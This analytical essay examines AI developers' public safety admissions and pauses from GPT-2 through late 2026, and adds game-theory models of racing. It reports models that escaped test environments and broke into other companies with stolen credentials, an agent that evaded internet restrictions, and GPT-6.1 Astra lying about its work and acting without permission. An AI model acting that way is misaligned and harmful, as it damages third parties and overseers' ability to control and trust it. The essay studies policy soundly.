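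In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Mowshowitz writes that the company felt forced to dismiss them, so the dismissals alone are not evidence of retaliation. They may still have made the remaining staff more cautious.

A resignation is persuasive because someone who gives up a large salary to issue a warning probably believes it. But former employees usually still have to keep technical secrets, so they can tell the public that they have lost confidence but often can't say exactly why. They also lose their access on the day they leave, and the company loses a person who might have argued against the next release. When Robinson left OpenAI, the company lost the person who had been writing its admissions.

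### Do admissions lead to anything?

When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, it hoped that publicising the gaps in its safeguards would raise public awareness and so lead to better policy. Karnofsky was less sure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that when a company says what safety requires and admits that it won't do all of it alone, regulators might dismiss its recommendations as empty talk, or they might decide that they can't leave safety to companies. He thought there was truth in both conclusions.

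The events of 2026, mostly the break-ins, offer some support for Anthropic's hope. The break-ins prompted a congressional inquiry within two weeks and added to a wider discussion of slowing AI development, in which some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for coordination. But OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public at about the same time and would have caused alarm whatever Anthropic had disclosed. The White House accord that followed in September has no legal force.

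The risk ratings seem to have had much less effect. In his second letter, written nineteen days after Anthropic published the August Risk Report, Casar asked in detail about the break-ins but did not mention the new misalignment rating or the 133 million exchanges without biological filters. Officials can act more easily on an event with victims and a date than on a change from one undefined adjective to another. If Anthropic wants its reports to build support for regulation, it would do better to define each rating, for example as a range of probabilities, and say what it thinks governments should do at each level.

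The opposing claim is that admissions become routine if nothing happens after them. Karnofsky made a similar claim about the escape clause, which he expected a company could invoke without alarming anyone. Robinson began his warning by conceding that such warnings had become "something of a cliché". Warnings do not seem to have deterred investors either. Anthropic's offering set its record even though critics had published a statement about the risks the company was taking the day before the listing. That statement has since gathered more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Nobel laureates. Buyers may have judged the risks small, expected the public to bear most of them, or taken a warning about powerful models as a sign that the models were valuable.

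The admissions led to real improvements. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own break-ins, and Anthropic's disclosure led to new rules for outside testers. These changes came quickly because they were relatively easy for the companies to make. There is weaker evidence that admissions lead to improvements when a shortfall is hard to fix, such as reasoning that has become harder to read.

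Routine reporting can also be a sign that a safety system is working. American pilots and air traffic controllers report their mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if they report them within ten days. Nobody treats each report as a scandal. The system works because specialists study the reports for patterns and a regulator with power over every airline can act on what they find. AI developers have begun to publish similar reports, but they have no such regulator.

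Anthropic's policy provides no substitute. Karnofsky explains that if the company went ahead with a model it considered high-risk, it would have to give its reasoning in a Risk Report, compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic's schedule is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. It will be the first whose readers include public shareholders.

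## When have developers held a model back?

Developers have publicly stopped or slowed something on safety grounds about a dozen times since 2019, mostly in 2026, even though a developer gives up less by describing a gap in its safeguards than by stopping because of one. Nearly all known cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some involved a finished model with one function switched off, and others involved a training run that had not yet begun.

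The record of withheld models depends on what companies choose to reveal. A developer that drops a model usually has no duty to tell anyone, and a developer that misses a release date for ordinary engineering reasons can say it delayed the model out of caution. In most cases, outsiders know little beyond the company's own explanation.

### Two early cases

OpenAI held back a model four years before the first responsible scaling policy. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but published only a small version. OpenAI explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence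 of misuse.

OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment, and no earlier commitment required it. In August 2019 two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves. For the last few months that OpenAI withheld its model, people could already get a similar one elsewhere.

The second case came in 2025, when OpenAI was preparing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Altman postponed the release in June for research reasons, and again on 11 July to run more safety tests. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement. Its researchers had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the High threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework.

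The framework required OpenAI to assess the model but did not require the company to withhold it based on that finding. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K2 model on the day Altman announced the delay.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to large technology and security companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

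The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's policy, also reports that a group of Discord users got into Mythos Preview on its first day. If so, more people had access during the limited release than Anthropic intended.

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He must be counting from before the April announcement. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, and Amodei benefits from a reputation for sacrifice. A company short of computing power may also give up less than it seems to when it restricts a large, expensive model. But selling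 early access to a few dozen organisations surely earned Anthropic less than selling access to everyone would have.

No promise required Anthropic to hold the model back. It had removed its pause commitment six weeks before the announcement, and hacking ability did not trigger either of its remaining promises to delay. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei considered the decision one of the company's costliest acts of restraint.

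### The halts after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's halts in the summer of 2026 began with an accident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's data processing systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in mid-July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken in during a security test, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and a more powerful research prototype.

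Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI first paused training of one of the models involved and strengthened the isolated environment from which the models had escaped. Altman compared the episode to science fiction and said no earlier incident had affected him as strongly.

On 18 August, OpenAI described a later, wider halt, saying it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* noted that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, and kept serving its existing models to customers throughout.

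The break-in was probably only one of the causes. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking, at which its framework calls for halting development. OpenAI never said that this clause had forced it to stop, but a company that expected to cross the threshold within weeks had a reason to get its safeguards ready first.

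Anthropic also slowed down in August, after finding that Claude models had broken into real organisations. It halted security tests by outside partners and paused its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks. For part of the summer, two leading competitors were both holding back some of their training, though they had not agreed to do so. Each was repairing its systems after a separate accident and resumed when it was ready.

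Other companies showed less restraint after accidents, as far as outsiders can tell. KTVU lists a break-in by Meta's Muse model, disclosed on 5 August, that happened because a misconfigured test gave the model internet access. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in mid-September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown. It is unclear how long Meta waited or whether the break-in was the reason.

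After questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company restricting a model under a written policy. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in any field. Two days later it began releasing Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

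Releasing Astra without restrictions would have violated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework also gave staff a reason to evaluate the model's hacking ability and formally rate it before launch.

But OpenAI decided which restrictions were enough, and the first release came less than four weeks after its warning of 7 August. The framework therefore affected the form of Astra that customers got more than the release date. That may be a good result if the refusals hold up, because a developer that can reliably block one dangerous function does not need to withhold the rest of the model.

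### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run and, within a few days, announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The pause was broader than the August halt because it covered tests and some everyday internal use as well as one kind of training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

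OpenAI evidently cared about the gap that let the agent query a chatbot, because the agent might also have reached something else. The query was trivial compared with a break-in at another company, and OpenAI reacted quickly by the standards of the previous summer.

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

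OpenAI told the newspaper that the training pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. The company gave up a release and some of the later training, but it kept the base model, which comes from the first and most expensive stage of training. It hoped to build later GPT-6 models from that base with more reinforcement learning.

Altman told CNBC that the cancellation was a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users. His explanation is believable, because a coding assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. But it makes the case weaker evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice. OpenAI also still had a current flagship to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Even so, Jain described the faults publicly when OpenAI could have let the October date pass without comment.

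Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond in kind by releasing no new model at the Opus or Mythos level until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own model or another company caught up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with Mythos available only to vetted organisations. Google's Gemini 4 may have caught up by then, which would have met his exception. Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

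### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Three weeks after those releases, Anthropic announced restraint of its own. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he proposes. He describes four separate restrictions, but much of the press coverage did not distinguish between them.

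In the case that made headlines, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

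A second restriction applies to finished models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches and has no end date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage in full but opens by treating the pause and the six-week delay as one event. Scripps News, which carried CNN's report, treats them as separate.

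The same passage briefly mentions a third restriction, on a frontier model that Amodei does not name. Anthropic had delayed the model's full internal deployment and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. This may be the most interesting of the four restrictions because, unlike a hold on release, it guards against harm inside the company.

The fourth is a rule for future models. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During that time, staff can still use the model for security and safety research once they have confirmed it is safe to use in-house, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. The rule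 is an experiment, and Anthropic had not reported applying it to a model when it made the announcement.

### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese companies.

The delay will probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, though. Smaller research projects continue. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that they will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. What the staff learn in those weeks may improve the eventual training run, and Anthropic can use the computers it had reserved for pretraining to do other work.

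Moving staff may cost Anthropic more than the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They will stay there indefinitely, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are being moved too. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, cited the transfer as a sign that Anthropic was doing more than waiting.

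Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and is replacing outside software with its own. It is also reworking its training data and reinforcement learning exercises to improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before adopting a significant new training method, staff now assess whether it would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

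Critics doubt that much of this was a sacrifice. One wrote on X that Anthropic had missed its schedule by six weeks and rebranded the delay as moral restraint. Tech Trenches argues more carefully that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the products that would earn money that quarter, were also all on sale by 9 November.

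Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. It told investors that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft, and listed this among the risks to its business. Five weeks later, Amodei publicly presented the same decision as an example of responsible practice and added alignment to the reasons.

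The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in one carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts this but says that no outsider can check the timeline. That is slightly overstated, since METR's team inside Anthropic could presumably find out whether a large pretraining run had begun. It would be harder for the team to find out whether Anthropic would have been ready to start one in November.

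No earlier promise required the delay. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but neither applied. Competitors are close behind, according to Amodei, and nobody claims that they have all contained the risk.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic judged that its security was not good enough for the model it was about to train, a case the 2023 policy would have covered. Anthropic did roughly what that policy had required, nine months after withdrawing it. But this time it chose the standard and the length of the delay when it made the decision, so it can end the delay without breaking a promise.

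It is harder to tell whether a promise required the hold on general release. If the classifiers had fallen below the ASL-3 level that Anthropic still promises for chemical and biological weapons, that promise would have required action. Amodei describes a different problem, which is that the classifiers were not good enough for models more capable than those already on sale. Anthropic therefore seems to have chosen the hold rather than been obliged to make it, though he does not say which kinds of misuse worried the company.

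### The law Amodei wants

Most of the essay is about legislation. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or sells it, and to make companies report serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models and could block their training, internal use or release if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would also have to host embedded evaluators.

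He also wants a longer version of Anthropic's trial 14-day wait to apply to all developers. A company with a significantly more powerful model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the period. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people taking part. He thinks current systems can't do this but may be able to in the near future.

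His last proposal is a legally binding if-then commitment, under which the authorities could stop training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards. Johnson writes that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power available for AI research, but prefers halts tied to safeguards because they give companies an incentive to build safer technology. In 2023, METR made much the same argument for voluntary policies.

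### What the share price can tell us

Anthropic's shares were up about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported that morning, and many accounts gave only that figure. The shares closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The rise could be read as a sign that caution costs a company nothing, or even pays.

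One day's trading can't support that conclusion, because several other things happened that day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article for investors, mentions speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, and reports of a coming Anthropic announcement about encryption. MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which requires funds that track those indexes to buy them, whatever their managers think of safety.

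The rest of the market also rose, with the Nasdaq index gaining 1.45 percent. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had announced no delay, gained 7.4 percent. He thinks Anthropic's safety measures may have increased trust in the company, but also that investors were looking for a bargain after Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price the week before.

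To measure an announcement's effect on a share price, economists normally compare that day's change with the change they would have expected without the announcement. Estimating the expected change requires a long history of how the share moves with the market, and Anthropic had been listed for only seven trading days. Its shares had risen 10.98 percent on the previous trading day, a Friday, when Amodei had not published an essay. A further rise of 16 percent on the Monday is not obviously unusual for such a volatile share.

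Even a perfect estimate of the share price's response to the essay would not measure the cost of the delay. Investors had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus since October, and if they had already allowed for its cost, the price would not fall when Amodei repeated the news. The essay also contained things investors might like, such as faster software development with Claude and a call for rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors too. Any cost of starting pretraining late will appear when the next model is released and customers compare it with what rivals are selling by then.

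The price movement is still some evidence against executives' fear that shareholders will revolt at any mention of a delay. A newly listed company announced that it was delaying its next model, and investors did not punish it that day, though the delay was only six weeks.

### OpenAI's essay, and its unfinished pause

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published theirs. UA.News describes it as a proposal for flexible limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The proposal concerns later models and does not show what happened to the pause OpenAI had announced in September.

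OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly that the pause is over, but there are signs that it has ended, at least in part. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors cover its largest reinforcement learning run to date and the study of models during training. OpenAI would probably not have arranged this if it expected to train nothing. However, OpenAI might have completed the large run before the pause, and the agreements do not state when training resumed or which safeguards made OpenAI confident enough to resume it.

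This is a serious gap in the record. When OpenAI announced the pause, it set a condition for ending it. Outsiders can't judge whether the company kept its word without knowing when and why it considered that condition met.

Anthropic and OpenAI are at least discussing a common measure. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a way of expressing pretraining loss. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, which companies rarely reveal. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. He also notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

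OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August 2026, but a limit on pretraining loss would not have required that pause. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that year for deceiving users and exceeding its authority, then planned to make better models from the same base. Pretraining loss would be identical for the shelved model and the ones OpenAI hopes to sell, so it could not be used to tell them apart. Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements, and these cases suggest that developers would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

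### How many halts did a promise compel?

The table leaves out Anthropic's 14-day wait, which is a rule for future models. "None known" means no rival is known to have stopped in response.

| Case, and when the company disclosed it | What it held back | For how long | Main trigger | Did an earlier written promise require it? | Known cost | Did rivals stop too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Weights of the larger versions | Nine months | Fear of misuse | No | None stated | No; others published a copy |
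| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Weights | 25 days | Wish for more tests | No | None stated | No; Moonshot released a model that day |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General access | About two months after the announcement | Hacking ability | No | Much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | None known |
| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Hugging Face break-in, and Astra's growing hacking ability | Perhaps in part | Not disclosed | Anthropic paused some work after its own break-ins |
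| Anthropic's tests and training, August 2026 | Outside security tests; riskier training exercises | Several weeks | Its own break-ins | No | Not disclosed | OpenAI paused some work after its own break-in |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Advanced hacking functions | No end date | Critical rating | Yes, but OpenAI chose the safeguards | Not disclosed | None known |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Training, tests and use with tools | End not announced | Agent evaded internet restrictions | Perhaps in part | Not disclosed | None known |
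| Meta's Muse model, September 2026 | Release | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | No sign of it | Not disclosed | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Cancelled | Deception and exceeding instructions in tests | Not on OpenAI's account | One release | No; Anthropic and Google released models that autumn |
| Anthropic's next model, October 2026 (in its prospectus) | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | New internal standard | No | Six weeks, partly offset | None known |
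| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | General release | Until classifiers improve | Weak misuse classifiers | Probably not | Some launches delayed | None known |
| An unnamed Anthropic model, November 2026 | Full internal use | Not stated | Unfinished tests and monitoring | Probably not | Not disclosed | None known |

A written commitment clearly required the developer to act in one of these twelve cases, the restriction of GPT-6 Astra, which was a condition on release rather than a halt. Three cases followed incidents. In the other eight, the company acted on its own judgement, usually after seeing what a model could do or how it behaved. No developer said in any of the twelve cases that its published policy required it to stop.

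Some of these cases could fit in more than one group. OpenAI's framework may have obliged it to pause in September, even though the company cited the incident. Meta's delay might belong with the incidents. Motives are also hard to tell apart from outside. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, and at other times is forced to act in ways that are not obvious. But even if two or three cases were moved to a different group, most would still not be covered by any written promise.

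This count is not a fair measure of what promises achieve, because a policy that gets safeguards built on time, as Anthropic's did in May 2025, prevents a halt and so adds nothing to the table. Little also remained after February 2026 that could have compelled Anthropic to halt. Still, the record suggests that a company may hold a model back without having promised to. These voluntary delays have been short. Where the length is known, the longest since GPT-2 lasted about two months, or four if Amodei's dating of the Mythos delay is right. No developer has yet chosen to wait anywhere near the years that Karnofsky thought better security might require.

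## Why do developers rarely pause alone?

A leading AI developer that pauses for six weeks can expect to still be near the front of the industry when it resumes. After a three-year pause it probably won't be, and it may no longer have the money to catch up. Most explanations of why companies avoid long pauses start with this difference, but they disagree about whether a company that could withstand a long pause should take one.

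### How much time a lead can buy

A six-week delay is "very substantial," as Amodei said, when American companies rarely lead each other by more than a few months and rarely lead Chinese companies by more than six to twelve months. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival keeps up its pace, a six-week delay would halve the company's lead. A one-year delay would put the company nine months behind that rival and zero to six months behind Chinese developers.

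The losses also compound. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and the best researchers. A company that loses all three has less computing power and fewer people for its next model, so it falls further behind even after it resumes.

A lone developer therefore can't gain much time for safety research by pausing. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. No company has a lead that long. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he adds that even the American lead over China is far too short.

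This arithmetic assumes that the followers keep moving at the same speed, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American companies, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. They train on the answers of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy similar training exercises more cheaply. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

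But this only works if all the leading American companies hold back. If Anthropic stopped alone, its followers could follow OpenAI or Google instead. A company therefore loses more of its lead in a month's pause if it stops alone than if the whole American industry stops with it.

### Three games

Whether companies could stop together depends on what each of them wants. Game theorists study such problems by giving each player a payoff for every combination of choices. In the table, two companies, Leader and Chaser, each decide whether to pause or race. The payoffs are invented, higher numbers are better, and Leader's payoff comes first.

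| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Determined rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 1 |
| Leader pauses, Chaser races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Leader races, Chaser pauses | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Leader does better by racing, whatever Chaser does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if Chaser pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if Chaser races. Chaser is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 by pausing together. Promises don't help, because each company would gain by breaking its own. A treaty works if it takes more than 1 point from any company that races.

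Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes sustain a pause without a treaty. Suppose each of two companies threatens to race forever if the other cheats once. A company that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round, so pausing is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least one in three. If cheating takes an extra round to detect, that chance must be at least about 58 percent. Executives who believe that the next model may settle the race will put the chance much lower, so the threat won't deter them.

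In the assurance game, the 3 and the 4 are swapped, so pausing together is worth 4 to each company and racing while the rival pauses is worth 3. Each company would now rather pause with its rival than beat it, perhaps because it expects to share in any catastrophe. It still doesn't want to pause alone, which is worth 0, while racing against a rival that also races is worth 1. If Leader thinks Chaser will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so Leader should pause if q is above one half. Each company therefore needs good evidence that the other has stopped, but a promise to pause if the other does is worth keeping even without a penalty for breaking it.

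Karnofsky thinks the real situation is worse than either of these. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the prisoner's dilemma does not fit today's race, because some unnamed companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by another developer "as an opportunity rather than a warning". A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a lone pause, so this alone doesn't set today's race apart. But he also says he doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem, which suggests that these companies would not want a shared pause either.

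The last column of the table gives Chaser those preferences. A mutual pause would keep Chaser in second place, so it gets only 1 point from pausing together and 2 from racing together. It races whatever Leader does, and Leader, expecting this, races too. Verification would only confirm that Chaser is racing. A treaty would have to penalize Chaser by more than 3 points for racing, and Chaser wouldn't sign it voluntarily. Leader could pay Chaser to sign, perhaps with a share of revenue or access to its technology, since Leader gains 3 points from a mutual pause and Chaser loses only 1. Failing that, a government would have to impose the pause on both.

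*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The preprint reaches similar cases from a more general model, in which the outcome depends on the gap between two players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In one of the four possible outcomes, both players would like to pause but fear being exploited, as in the assurance game. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints.

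According to the article, the developer that is behind stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when its supply of chips is cut. The table gives some idea why. If Chaser expects disasters to take more than 3 points off its payoff from racing, it will pause without any treaty, because that expected loss deters it as a fine would.

### What the race models add

A company can also choose how carefully to race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster.

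A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When all the teams know each other's skill, the leader can choose a safety level of up to its lead divided by e. Above that level, the second team does better by cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, which makes a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.2, leaving an 80 percent chance of disaster. The maximum rises to 0.4 if enmity falls to 0.5, and to complete safety if enmity falls to 0.2.

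In a model by Armstrong and his colleagues, adding teams or enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also increases as teams learn more about each other's abilities, which complicates the case for openness. Companies in the assurance game benefit from knowing whether a rival has paused, but those in Armstrong's model become more reckless if they know how close the rival is. An inspector would avoid part of this problem by confirming that a company is keeping to its safeguards without revealing how good its next model is.

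The model is bleak partly because of its assumptions. It has one race and one winner, and the teams can't make agreements, sign up customers who value safety, or get sued. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield put more weight on such things in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat safety as a collective action problem among companies whose incentives other people can change, and they list five things that make cooperation more likely:

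- more trust that others will cooperate
- a larger gain from cooperating together
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone
- a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival
- a larger shared loss if nobody cooperates

These correspond to q and the four payoffs in the table. Askell and her colleagues suggest joint research on shared safety problems, more outside oversight, and correcting false beliefs about how desperate the race is. Correcting those beliefs matters because a company that wrongly thinks its rivals are determined to race will race too.

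Outsiders can't tell for certain whether executives who say they would slow down if others did are in an assurance game or in a prisoner's dilemma in which they would later cheat. The industry probably includes companies of both kinds, and if even one rival near the front is determined to continue, that may be enough to stop several willing companies from pausing.

### Should a careful company stop?

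Even a company that could sustain a long pause might think it wrong to take one, as Karnofsky does. In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic's founders expected the company to make AI as a whole less risky than it would be without Anthropic. It could publish safety methods for others to adopt, and rivals would copy practices that attracted good staff.

A frontier model can also help protect people, as when Anthropic gave software companies early access to Mythos Preview. Safety researchers need strong models to study because weaker ones may not misbehave in the same ways. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying the models of that period to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A company that stopped training would gradually lose these ways of reducing the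 risk from other developers.

This argument depends on effects that nobody can estimate to within a few percentage points. Suppose two careless developers each add 10 points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a careful one adds 4. If the careful developer's presence cuts what each rival adds to 7, the total is 18, and its departure would raise the total to 20. If its presence also makes its rivals hurry, so that each still adds 9, the total is 22 and the world would be safer without it.

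Amodei accepts that the second effect exists. He thinks a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the improvement in practices doesn't justify the racing. He also notes that a company can set an example from second place.

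A more general objection is that any developer can say this about itself. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five keep going. The industry's history supports the objection. OpenAI's founders worried about Google controlling advanced AI. Some of OpenAI's staff lost confidence in its direction and founded Anthropic. Elon Musk, after years of criticising OpenAI, founded xAI. People repeatedly responded to a developer they distrusted by starting another one, and the race now has more competitors.

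A company may be right that it is making the world safer, but its own opinion is poor evidence, since its leaders would probably believe this even if it were false. They could make the claim more believable by naming a result that would change their minds and letting an outsider judge whether it had occurred.

The argument also justifies less than companies tend to want. It gives a careful developer a reason to stay near the frontier, but not to extend its lead. Although it is a strong argument against stopping for years, it is a weak one against a delay of several weeks. A company three months ahead could spend two of those months on safety and keep most of its influence. It could also train a model and use it for defence or safety research without selling it to everyone, though it needs some sales to pay for the next one.

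### A false alarm or a warning

Karnofsky objects to pausing in the grey zone because he thinks people would take the pause for a false alarm. The opposing view is that people would believe a company that gave up a great deal of money to warn them.

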